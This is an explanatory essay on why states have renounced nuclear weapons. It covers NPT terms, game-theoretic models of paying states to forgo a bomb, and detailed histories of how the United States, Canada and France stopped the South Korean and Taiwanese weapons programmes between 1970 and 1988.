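# Security guarantees and rewards that led states to renounce nuclear weapons

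## What a state gives up and what it can be offered in return

Nuclear renunciation is a state's decision to give up its nuclear weapons or a programme to build them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Others began programmes or inherited weapons, then gave them up. South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, which protected both. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke apart in 1991. Libya agreed to dismantle its programme in 2003. Each of these states dealt with a patron, a stronger state that offered protection, money, technology or diplomatic acceptance in return, usually alongside a threat. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran also received offers, but those bargains failed or later collapsed.

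### Fissile material, latency and the treaty

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Weapon builders use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the useful isotope. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few percent for an ordinary power reactor, or to around 90 percent for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

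Outsiders who want to stop a weapons programme concentrate on these two processes, which *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) calls the "technical chokepoint" on the way to a bomb. Knowledge of weapon design is a much poorer target. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, recounts in the magazine Asterisk that it did not stay secret for long, and even countries of modest means proved able to use it. Inspectors can watch a plant that makes the material, and exporters can refuse to equip it, but the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel.

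A country with such a plant has nuclear latency, which means it could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some latency as a hedge. States that renounce nuclear weapons can therefore give up very different amounts of this ability. A state might scrap a weapon design but keep its centrifuges, or it might ship everything abroad and have to start again if it later wanted a weapon.

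The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, sets the general terms. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons and agree not to pass them on. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, which Article IV calls an "inalienable right", and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no timetable.

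The treaty allows enrichment and reprocessing as long as the state accepts monitoring and keeps to peaceful use. A state can therefore receive the civilian reward and end up with more latency than it had before. American governments have tried to prevent this through separate agreements. Volpe recounts that in 2004 President George W. Bush asked the leading nuclear exporters to stop selling either technology to states that lacked it, but they could not agree. The Obama administration then made some of its own nuclear cooperation agreements conditional on the partner giving up both. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan accepted, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had not when Volpe wrote.

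The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not guarantee the security of states that renounce nuclear weapons. According to Knopf's *Security Assurances* (2010), states without nuclear weapons asked for such promises, but the nuclear states refused to put any into the text. A renouncing state therefore has to obtain any protection through a separate alliance, declaration or memorandum.

### Guarantees and assurances

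A security guarantee is a commitment to defend another state if someone attacks it. When the defender has nuclear weapons and is prepared to use them for its ally, the guarantee includes a nuclear umbrella, which strategists also call extended deterrence. A security assurance is a weaker promise not to attack, or to consult if an attack comes, with no duty to defend. The Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which Ukraine received when it joined the NPT, contains assurances but no guarantee.

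Knopf, a political scientist, uses "assurance" more widely, for any attempt to convince another state that its security will not suffer harm. He calls an assurance positive if the sender promises to come to the recipient's aid, as in the NATO treaty, and negative if the sender promises not to attack or threaten the recipient. This wide sense suits a general theory of how states calm one another's fears, but it groups together promises of very different strength. Knopf (2009), in *Security Assurances and Nonproliferation*, reports a US State Department analysis which found that nearly every country in the world already had some form of American security assurance. Very few of those countries could expect American soldiers to fight for them. In the cases that follow, "assurance" has the narrower sense, which preserves that distinction.

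The positive and negative promises also conflict. To maintain a nuclear umbrella, a patron needs a sizeable arsenal and visible readiness to use it. That readiness makes its pledge never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states harder to believe.

Even with a formal guarantee, allies worry that their protector will abandon them in a crisis or drag them into a war of its own. During the Cold War, they had a specific reason to doubt their protector, because using nuclear weapons on their behalf would invite retaliation against its own territory. Britain and France built their own bombs even though they had a nuclear-armed ally.

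### Rewards, threats and the case in between

An inducement is a benefit that the patron offers another state in return for doing what the patron asks, while coercion is a threat of harm or loss if that state refuses. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that lifting sanctions is often wrongly listed as a reward, when it is the end of a punishment. This matters when counting what a patron gave, because a state that gets its frozen money back is better off than it was under sanctions, but may be no better off than before they began.

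A coercive threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. Pauly finds that policymakers neglect this assurance, and suggests that this is one reason threats fail so often. By one count he cites, stronger states achieved their aims in only 36 percent of attempts to compel a weaker one. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable, such as a larger force, a wider coalition or harsher sanctions laws, make it less believable that the punishment will stop. The coercing state may use the same sanctions to pursue other grievances. Allies or legislators it does not control may punish the target anyway. A state that confesses to a secret programme may also reveal unknown offences and so invite new demands.

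Withdrawing a benefit falls between a reward and a threat. Suppose a patron has stationed troops in an allied country for twenty years to help it. If the patron now says that they will leave unless the ally closes its reprocessing project, the ally stands to lose help it already has. In this form of pressure, called alliance coercion, the patron does not have to mobilise any soldiers, but it must make the ally believe that its troops would really leave. Robichaud describes the protection that both superpowers gave their allies as transactional in this sense, since an ally had to forgo nuclear weapons to receive it.

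### The price of a programme

A state offered a reward for renouncing nuclear weapons might take it and build the bomb anyway. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) analyses this problem using a game in which the two sides bargain repeatedly, with no fixed end. The patron pays in every period, and the other state could start building in any period. If the payments stop, it builds. If it builds, it loses the payments and has to pay for the weapons. Not building saves that money, leaving a surplus for the two sides to divide, so both do better by keeping the deal going.

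A simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the price comes about. Say that a bomb is worth v to the state in each period, that building it costs c once, and that the state values a benefit one period away at d times the same benefit now. Assume also that the bomb is ready at once and lasts. Building is then worth v/(1 − d) − c in total, and a payment of x in every period is worth x/(1 − d). The state accepts the payment if

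x ≥ v − (1 − d)c

With v = 10, c = 40 and d = 0.9, the bomb brings the state benefits of 100 and costs 40, a net gain of 60. A payment of 6 per period is also worth 60, so 6 is the least the state will accept. If the bomb would cause the patron 10 in damage per period, the patron gains by paying anything under 10.

Most of what patrons do in practice changes v or c.

| Situation in the illustration (d = 0.9) | v | c | Lowest acceptable payment |
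|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| A guarantee makes the bomb less useful | 7 | 40 | 3 |
| Sanctions or export controls make building dearer | 10 | 70 | 3 |
| Both together | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| The state has already spent half the cost | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| The state has surrendered its equipment | 10 | 90 | 1 |

A guarantee lowers v because a state with a nuclear-armed defender already has much of what a bomb would give it. Export controls raise c by forcing the state to make or smuggle what it could otherwise have bought. A foreign supplier of sensitive technology lowers c. For a state that inherits finished weapons, c is mainly the cost of gaining operational control (the ability to launch and detonate them) and of keeping them in working order.

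The table also applies to coercion within alliances. A patron that threatens to withdraw its guarantee is threatening to raise v from 7 back to 10. If the ally gives in, the patron gets its way without having to withdraw the guarantee. If the patron has to carry out the threat, its frightened former ally has a stronger reason to build nuclear weapons.

The row for money already spent supports Volpe's advice to buy out a programme at the earliest technical stage. A state deciding whether to stop counts only future costs, so each finished plant leaves it less to save by stopping and raises the reward it will require. Volpe acknowledges that paying early creates moral hazard, because a state may feign interest in a bomb to get the reward. Knopf cites the scholar Ariel Levite's suggestion that Italy did something like this to gain closer ties with its ally.

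Spaniel finds that the patron pays nothing in two situations. In one, building is so expensive that the state would not do it anyway, which in the illustration happens once c reaches 100. In the other, the patron can credibly threaten to attack before the bomb is ready, and this deters the state. Deals occur between these two extremes. Oddly, this means a would-be nuclear state can gain from a higher building cost. When building is very cheap, the price of a deal climbs towards 10, and the patron gains little by paying it. The patron may then consider force, according to *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post on an early version of the model. The post also mentions that this version makes a large simplification by assuming nobody can build in secret.

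Permanent disarmament creates a harder problem. Patrons want equipment destroyed or shipped out, and in the illustration this cuts what the patron must offer from 6 to 1. The patron is then tempted to give only 1. A state that received 6 at first and 1 in every later period would get a total of 15, when it could have had 60 by building. If it sees this coming, it refuses to disarm, even though a steady 6 would have suited both sides. This is the commitment problem. The state does not believe the patron's promise because the patron will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) makes this one of two main explanations of why states build despite the deals on offer. Pauly illustrates the same mechanism with Czechoslovakia, which ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938 and lost its border fortifications along with the land.

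There are two partial remedies. The patron could pay most of the price at the start. A first payment of 51 would make up for later payments of only 1 each, and with 100 at stake from the bomb, the patron could afford it. This works for cash or a shipment of reactor fuel, but not for protection, which a patron can only supply year by year. Alternatively, the state could seal its equipment and keep it at home, so that rebuilding stays fairly cheap and the patron has a reason to keep providing the reward. The patron would then get much less disarmament in return.

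Spaniel's other explanation is uncertainty about how capable the state is of building a weapon, or what it has already done, which the patron may not know. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010) focuses on this uncertainty. In its one-round game, the state secretly decides whether to arm, and the patron then attacks or makes an offer without knowing that decision or how badly the state wants a bomb. A strategy of arming with certainty in order to sell the weapons fails, because a state that expected an offer could collect the payment without the expense of arming. But a patron sure that the state was unarmed would offer nothing.

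A state is paid to give up nuclear weapons only if it keeps the patron unsure how strongly it wants them. Even then, the payment must be less than the cost of a war against an armed opponent, and no more than the damage the patron fears from a strongly motivated state multiplied by the probability that it faces one. Benson and Wen use these conditions to explain why Washington bargained with North Korea but never tried to pay Israel to give up its weapons. They judge Israel at least as motivated as North Korea to have the bomb, but Israel's weapons worried the United States far less.

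The two models differ on when a patron provides a reward because they describe different situations. Spaniel's repeated game fits a programme whose progress outsiders can follow and a reward both sides expect to continue, while Benson and Wen's single-round model fits a suspected programme and a settlement meant to be final.

Both models combine all of a state's motives into one number, v. A promise of protection does little to lower v if the state wants a bomb for prestige or to satisfy a faction at home. Knopf expects assurances to matter mainly where fear of attack is a large part of the motive. Other states may hardly want a bomb at all. Robichaud sees little military or political value in one for most NPT members, and thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have counted for more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* (Spaniel 2019) observes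 that more than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have done so and attributes the difference to agreements, which probably gives them too much credit. States that do not want a bomb need no inducement to forgo one, so the gap between capable and armed states cannot measure what agreements achieved without evidence from the negotiations themselves.

### Questions for each case

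The evidence begins with the patron's leverage, which might have been troops on which an ally depended, a loan, a supply of reactor fuel, or the power to attack. This leverage determined how far the patron could reduce the benefits of having a bomb or increase the drawbacks. The evidence also includes what the patron promised, and whether the wording obliged it to act or only to consult. Finally, it includes what the patron delivered, and whether it did so before or after the state had given up the means to rebuild its weapons program.

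It also matters whether the threat comes from a third party or from the state making the promise. The United States promised to help South Korea against North Korea, a third party. Libya wanted assurance that the United States itself would not overthrow its government, and Ukraine's main worry was Russia, which gave its promise in the Budapest Memorandum.

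## South Korea and Taiwan: two American allies stopped, 1970 to 1988

In 1970 the United States had defence treaties with both South Korea and Taiwan, and it kept troops and nuclear weapons in both. Each was a dictatorship with a hostile Communist neighbour. Leaders in both secretly worked towards a bomb because they doubted that American protection would last, and American officials spent much of the next two decades stopping them. The officials worried that a South Korean bomb would unsettle East Asia, and that a Taiwanese one would wreck the relationship the United States was building with China.

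Much of the American record is now public because the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has pressed for the release of diplomatic cables. The Korean record has gaps. President Park Chung-hee's papers may not have survived his assassination in 1979, so historians depend partly on interviews with retired officials.

### South Korea looks for plutonium

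In July 1969 President Richard Nixon told America's Asian allies to supply the soldiers for their own defence, a policy known as the Nixon Doctrine. Early in 1970 his administration decided to withdraw one of its two divisions from South Korea, and by the following year 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops had left. Park, a general who had taken power in a coup, objected strongly. He had sent Korean soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, and he had seen Washington respond cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites the historian Se Young Jang, who calls the withdrawal "a major catalyst" of Park's decision to seek nuclear weapons. By her account, Park feared that the United States would abandon South Korea if its wider strategy required doing so. In the early 1970s he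 launched a secret weapons effort, Project 890.

South Korea's main difficulty was getting plutonium. It was buying its first power reactor from the United States, and under a 1956 agreement it could not reprocess American fuel without American consent. Park's officials therefore turned to other suppliers. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) describes a plan in two stages. Canada would supply CANDU power reactors and an NRX research reactor, which use heavy water and make weapon-grade plutonium more easily than American light-water designs. Saint-Gobain, a French company, would then supply the technology to extract the plutonium. CANDU reactors also run on natural uranium, so their fuel did not have to pass through an American enrichment plant.

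Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, use Korean and American archives to trace South Korea's search for a reprocessing supplier. In January 1972 the Koreans approached two American companies and a Japanese one, but American opposition ended the effort. In May they turned to France, which had not joined the NPT and whose atomic energy commission sold technology abroad to help pay for its own programme. The two sides signed a memorandum in October 1974 and a contract in April 1975.

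American officials learned of South Korea's secret weapons programme gradually. In July 1974 the departing ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that most senior Korean defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. By November, aides to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had learned that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered bombs to be ready by 1977. That month a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Early in 1975 a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, uncovered more of the programme, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017).

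It is uncertain how close Park was to having a bomb. The aides thought South Korea could have one by 1980 if it broke its inspection commitments, while an interagency study in January 1975 put the date within ten years. A 1978 CIA review, which Hayes and Moon analyse in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, dates Park's authorisation of the programme to late 1974, well after the usual date for Project 890. In any case, he had no plutonium and no plant to separate it, so the Americans could put pressure on his suppliers.

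In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied with almost no controls. Embarrassed, Canada dropped the sale of the research reactor to South Korea, at American request, and made the sale of a power reactor conditional on ratification of the NPT. The Korean National Assembly, which had not acted on the treaty since 1968, ratified it in March 1975. Jang's *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* finds that Canada's pressure was decisive and that the Korean government had agreed to ratify before the United States applied much pressure, though many accounts credit the Americans.

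Park gave up little at first by ratifying the treaty. It allowed reprocessing under inspection, and he signed the French contract the next month. South Vietnam's collapse that spring gave him stronger reasons to want a bomb. He told the Washington Post in June that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the American nuclear umbrella were removed.

### Pressure on Seoul, and on its suppliers

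The new American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach. Kissinger hesitated until the summer of 1975. Two of his advisers, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, had warned him that cancelling the French plant would leave "the basic incentives" for a Korean bomb in place. They thought South Korea wanted long-term nuclear guarantees that the United States could not give. State Department officials suspected that Kissinger was also wary of pressing "an already uncertain ally" too hard.

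He agreed once the other parties had. Canada supported the American position. According to *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, the French said they would accept a Korean cancellation if Saint-Gobain got back the $4 million it had spent. South Korea accepted that the United States had a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. Members of Congress were treating cancellation as a condition for loans from the Export-Import Bank, the government lender that would finance American reactor sales to South Korea.

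Sneider's instructions were to offer American support for talks on a multinational reprocessing plant for the region, if countries such as Japan agreed that there was a commercial need for one. He was also to warn that Congress would refuse the loans if South Korea went ahead alone. Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shing-yong turned him down on 8 September, saying that South Korea's own plant was for "study and research purposes" and that cancelling it would ruin the country's credibility with France. Sneider replied that Seoul was now jeopardising the loan for its second power reactor, Kori II.

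The Koreans had a serious complaint about fairness, since Japan was buying a much larger plant from the same French industry and had not yet ratified the NPT. Sneider told Lho that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the border zone with North Korea, and that China, the Soviet Union and the North would react to a South Korean plant. He reported to Washington that he had offered "constructive carrots" and made no progress.

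Korean officials also offered to let American technicians inspect the plant without limit. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, answered that inspections were irrelevant because his government objected to any such plant in South Korea. The Americans were demanding that an ally give up a latent weapons capability that the NPT allowed. In October Deputy Secretary Robert Ingersoll told the Korean ambassador that the supposedly tiny plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called this point "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to cancel, but Lho then refused a second time.

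By this stage even Sneider, the ambassador, wrote that he was reluctant to force a major confrontation with Park. In a cable that the National Security Archive has published, his embassy reported that the Koreans were "flirting with" the first stages of a nuclear capability but had a long way to go. It argued that the Americans could monitor the plant and would have other chances to intervene. Kissinger's advisers in Washington disagreed. They detected "an element of bluff" in the Korean refusals and wanted to keep up the pressure, while keeping in reserve a moratorium on the plant that would let Park retreat without losing face.

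On 2 December, Kissinger chose to increase the pressure. *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (Lord and Miller, 1975) set out the steps: Sneider would see the Korean prime minister, then Park if that failed, while Canada made a parallel approach and France was kept informed. Sneider now used the alliance as leverage, telling the Koreans that they were risking their political and security partnership with the United States as well as reactor finance. In May 1976, after the French deal had fallen through, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul pursued nuclear weapons.

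In a telegram from this period, the State Department instructed the embassy to "forestall" Korean attempts to extract more American commitments before Seoul decided whether to cancel the French contract. But according to a cable published by the National Security Archive, Nam, a Korean official, told the embassy in January 1976 that his government still needed "assurances on US positive actions". He was more worried about the deadline for signing the CANDU agreement with Canada, which was 26 January. The American experts coming to discuss nuclear cooperation would arrive only on the 22nd, and he did not think Seoul could cancel the French contract in time.

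The French government had also turned against the sale. According to Choi and Lee, President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted closer ties with Washington but feared how the Gaullists in his own government would react if he broke the contract himself. He asked President Gerald Ford to make South Korea cancel, and meanwhile withheld approval for the plant. A Korean official who met the French company in Japan in mid-December learned that Giscard doubted South Korea's peaceful intentions. Further Korean assurances did not change his mind, and South Korea cancelled the contract in late January 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that their countries and France had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

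Choi and Lee argue that Washington had to reward France for cooperating as well as put pressure on Seoul. France wanted help with ballistic missiles and an American mainframe computer, and the Ford administration was arranging missile aid during the same months. Their case is plausible, but it rests mainly on timing. Before any of this was settled, a senior French nuclear official had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object to a cancellation if the company was compensated. The missile aid may have made it easier for Giscard to resist his own atomic energy commission.

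The rewards to South Korea were modest. It got the Canadian reactor, and the Kori II project went ahead. American and Korean officials met in February and June 1976 to discuss more nuclear assistance, but they did not then revise the successor to the 1956 agreement, and nobody built a regional reprocessing plant. The weapons project outlasted the French contract. South Korea did not formally suspend it until December 1976, according to the Wilson Center, which published Jang's study.

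### Carter's withdrawal plan and the written umbrella

A few weeks later Jimmy Carter became president. He had promised in his campaign to withdraw American ground troops, the most visible part of the alliance, from South Korea, and he planned to do it over four or five years. Park had just shelved his weapons project under American pressure to preserve that alliance. In the terms of the earlier model, Carter's plan raised the value of a bomb to South Korea.

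It is harder to show that the South Korean programme revived as a result. The foreign minister said in 1977 that South Korea could reconsider its position on nuclear weapons if its security required it, and Park's engineers tested a ballistic missile in September 1978. In Hayes and Moon's account, his strategy for acquiring missiles, dual-use technology and fissile material lasted until that year. But the CIA review they discuss described the weapons programme as suspended. Park seems to have kept his engineers working and preserved the option of building nuclear weapons, without resuming the crash effort of 1974.

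The United States responded by strengthening its promise while it prepared to remove troops. The nuclear umbrella was already known, but it had rested on officials' remarks and on the American nuclear weapons deployed in South Korea since 1958. At the annual meeting of defence ministers in July 1978, Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, confirmed in the joint communiqué that South Korea was under the American nuclear umbrella and would remain so. The statement made clear to both Koreas that the American commitment included nuclear weapons, but it did not amend the defence treaty of 1953, which only committed each side to act against a common danger according to its constitutional processes.

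In November the two countries set up the Combined Forces Command, led by an American general with a Korean deputy. The general would command both countries' troops in wartime, which would make it harder for the United States to stay out of a war. He could also restrain the South Koreans from starting one. For a South Korean government worried about abandonment, the command had an advantage over a written promise because the United States could not dismantle it quietly.

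Carter's own advisers, as well as Park, resisted his troop withdrawal, according to History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*, which is based on declassified records. At a summit in June 1979, Park lectured Carter on the subject. New intelligence had also raised American estimates of the North Korean army. In July, Carter suspended the withdrawal after only about 3,000 troops had left.

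The head of South Korea's intelligence agency assassinated Park that October, and General Chun Doo-hwan seized power. Chun badly needed American recognition. Late in 1980 his government merged the institute that had worked on nuclear fuel technology into the main atomic research institute and dropped the word "atomic" from its name. In February 1981 he became one of the first foreign leaders to visit President Ronald Reagan, who assured him that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground forces. Many historians describe an understanding in which Chun closed what remained of the weapons work in return for this assurance and for acceptance as a legitimate ruler. The public communiqué contained no such exchange, and Chun had begun the reorganisation before he arrived. He had also made another concession by commuting the death sentence on the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung shortly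 before the visit. An understanding is likely, but it is hard to separate the nuclear part from everything else Chun wanted.

### Taiwan promises, and promises again

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Chiang Kai-shek, who had ruled Taiwan since losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949, concluded that American deterrence might not prevent a nuclear attack on the island. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, a CIA estimate later directly linked the Chinese test to his decision to found the Chungshan Institute, the military laboratory that first housed the weapons programme.

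Its offshoot, the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, bought from Canada the same model of research reactor that India used for its bomb. In 1969 the scientists also started work on a fuel plant, a reprocessing facility and a plutonium laboratory, with equipment from France, Germany, the United States and elsewhere. The Taipei Times (1999) took these details from research by David Albright and Corey Gay, who also found that Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974. One of the facilities was a "hot laboratory", shielded so that workers could handle radioactive material and separate small amounts of plutonium from spent fuel.

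Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and later that year the CIA produced an estimate of Taiwan's nuclear intentions. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes the estimate and the cables that followed. The CIA's analysts thought Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a bomb, partly because its leaders wondered how long they could "count on all-out US support". They calculated that the Canadian reactor could supply plutonium for two weapons a year, but did not expect a deliverable weapon before 1978. They also doubted that Taiwan would actually build or test a bomb, because doing so might provoke China into attacking and would certainly endanger Taiwan's tie with Washington.

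American officials would extract a pledge from Taiwan, send inspectors to check whether Taiwan was keeping it, and then demand a stronger one. In 1973 they learned that Taiwan was asking Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A visiting team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and the foreign minister replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, the deputy head of the embassy, would not guarantee that this was true.

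In the summer of 1976 the Americans had "conclusive evidence" of a secret Taiwanese effort to acquire reprocessing technology. Ambassador Leonard Unger raised the matter with Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son. In September Taiwan promised in writing to stop all activities related to reprocessing. Chiang also offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme. Within months American officials learned that the research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

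In January 1977 a team of American experts inspected the research institute and told its leaders what they would have to stop. The leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes", according to the reporting cable. Soon afterwards an inspector, probably from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit port outside the agency's controls. Someone could have removed spent fuel through it, though nobody found evidence that this had happened.

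The Carter administration no longer wanted to rely on pledges about reprocessing alone. In March it demanded that Taiwan:

- place all present and future nuclear facilities under its cooperation agreement with the United States
- end any work leading to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and heavy-water production
- suspend the research reactor and transfer its plutonium to the United States
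- avoid any other work that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

Chiang gave in the following month. Taiwan closed the hot laboratory, ended the Dutch deal and stopped the reactor. Only a few people at the institute knew why the reactor had stopped. The government told the rest it was undergoing routine maintenance.

The United States put pressure on Taiwan mainly through its electricity supply. Taiwan was building American nuclear power stations and needed licences for the equipment and fuel. Carter's officials warned that they might stop supporting those licences, as The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) recounts. In 1978 Congress strengthened the warning by passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which provided for cutting off exports to a country that broke its nuclear agreements.

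That summer the inspectors found signs of a secret enrichment programme, this time at the Chungshan Institute. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, now president. Chiang, whom Unger had never seen so annoyed, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He attributed this to Taiwan's vulnerability and its unusual relationship with the United States. A week later he assured Vance that Taiwan had no intention whatever of developing nuclear weapons.

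The rewards in these exchanges were mostly permission to continue civilian nuclear work. Taiwan could restart its research reactor once it agreed to accept safeguards and later convert the reactor to low-enriched fuel. American scientists helped Taiwan with permitted research. This also let them monitor their Taiwanese colleagues, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Unger wanted generous treatment for officials who favoured compliance, so that they would prevail over the discontented nuclear scientists. He also warned that the scientists' case would remain strong as long as Taiwan felt insecure.

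### A statute in place of a treaty

On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing from the new year and end its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Although Taiwan was losing its guarantee, Washington wanted it to reaffirm its renunciation of nuclear weapons. On 22 December a State Department lawyer was circulating a draft nuclear agreement in which Taiwan would confirm, confidentially, that it still considered itself bound by the NPT and by its secret promises of 1976 to 1978.

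Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in March 1979 to fill part of the gap, and Carter signed it in April. The 1954 treaty had committed the United States to act to meet an armed attack on Taiwan, in accordance with its constitutional processes. The Act states that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be of "grave concern" to the United States. It provides for the sale of defensive arms and requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist force against the island. If Taiwan comes under threat, the president must inform Congress, and the two decide together on a response, which could be to do nothing.

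The Act is therefore weaker than a guarantee, but because it provides for arms, it gives Taiwan more than a promise to consult. As an American law that Taiwan never signed, it creates no obligation to Taiwan. But it is harder for a president to end than the treaty was. Carter could end the treaty by giving notice, while a president would need Congress to repeal the Act.

American arms sales to Taiwan were also open to bargaining. In August 1982 the Reagan administration told China that it intended to reduce them gradually. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan’s Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan* discusses a secret memorandum that Reagan signed the same day, instructing his officials to interpret that commitment as conditional on China's continued restraint. Taiwan did not see the memorandum, which stayed secret until 2019, but it knew that the United States had declined earlier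 in 1982 to sell it a more advanced fighter aircraft.

### The second programme and the colonel who left

Within days after American recognition ended, the American embassy reported that some Taiwanese officials wanted to keep their nuclear options ambiguous. One senior official had told a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", though others at the meeting objected. Even so, an American inspection team found nothing suspicious in May 1979 and described the research institute's staff as highly cooperative.

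Taiwan resumed its weapons work in the 1980s. The aim was to be able to produce a weapon within three to six months of a decision, according to the publisher's description, on the Barnes & Noble site, of a book by Albright and Andrea Stricker. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, later said that the plan was to carry small warheads inside the auxiliary fuel tanks of Taiwan's new fighter, according to Lo and Chung in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. Taiwan had developed this fighter itself after failing to get the American one.

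Chang was also a CIA informant. In January 1988 he disappeared with his family on a supposed holiday and went to the United States. He gave the Reagan administration the evidence it needed to confront Taiwan, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. Chang later told Focus Taiwan that he had feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons. Chiang Ching-kuo died within days of Chang's departure, leaving a new president, Lee Teng-hui, to deal with the Americans.

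American officials visited the institute and found a new set of hot cells, the shielded chambers used for reprocessing. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but building the cells broke its earlier commitments. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the cells, shut down the Canadian reactor and have Lee sign another renunciation, at least the fifth assurance Taiwan had given in fifteen years. A senior Taiwanese officer has claimed that the programme had achieved a controlled nuclear reaction by then. Running any reactor involves such a reaction, so this would not mean that Taiwan had a working bomb.

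The timing suggests that the loss of the treaty encouraged the second programme, but Taiwan had also cheated in 1976, 1977 and 1978, while the treaty was still in force. Its leaders had doubted American support at least since Nixon went to Beijing. Lo and Chung, reporting Chang's account, attribute the weapons projects of the 1980s to China's growing military power. Taiwan probably never gave up the aim of having a nuclear option, and worked towards it when it thought it could avoid being caught.

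Taiwan gave way each time because the United States could still withhold a great deal after the defence treaty expired. By the mid-1980s six American-built reactors were supplying about half of Taiwan's electricity. The United States was also by far its most important source of weapons, and the only country likely to help if China attacked. The end of the treaty had made that help less certain, but a quarrel over a bomb could have ended it. A programme that had not yet produced a weapon offered no protection from China, which might have attacked to prevent one. The programme could have made Taiwan safer only if it was finished in secret, which was hard to do while the CIA had an agent near the top of the research institute.

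### Did the rewards matter?

The American bargaining position in the two cases can be set out as follows.

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States could withhold | Reactor loans and technology, troops, the nuclear umbrella | Reactor fuel and equipment, arms, the defence treaty until the end of 1979 |
| What it promised | Nuclear cooperation and a study of regional reprocessing, later an explicit umbrella | Nuclear cooperation under strict limits, later defensive arms |
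| What it delivered | Kori II, most of the troops, a combined command, no regional plant | Power reactors and fuel, arms with interruptions, no guarantee after 1979 |
| What the ally gave up | The French plant and then the weapons project | Reprocessing and enrichment work, then the research reactor |

Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, finds that both sanctions and inducements worked in South Korea, and that inducements are more likely to secure lasting cooperation from allies. Choi and Lee describe a government that was willing to end its programme in exchange for rewards and delayed its decision to get larger ones. They also cite earlier research that found South Korea accepted American terms after Ford promised to keep troops and tactical nuclear weapons in the country.

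The order of events in 1975 supports a different reading, that pressure rather than rewards led South Korea to cancel the plant. South Korea refused the American offers in September and again in the autumn, and the State Department then declined to improve them until Seoul cancelled. Between the refusals and the cancellation, the United States put the wider alliance at stake, Canada's signing deadline approached, and the French president blocked the plant. By January South Korea could not have obtained the plant by holding out. South Korean foreign ministry files also attribute Park's decision to strong American opposition, according to *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008).

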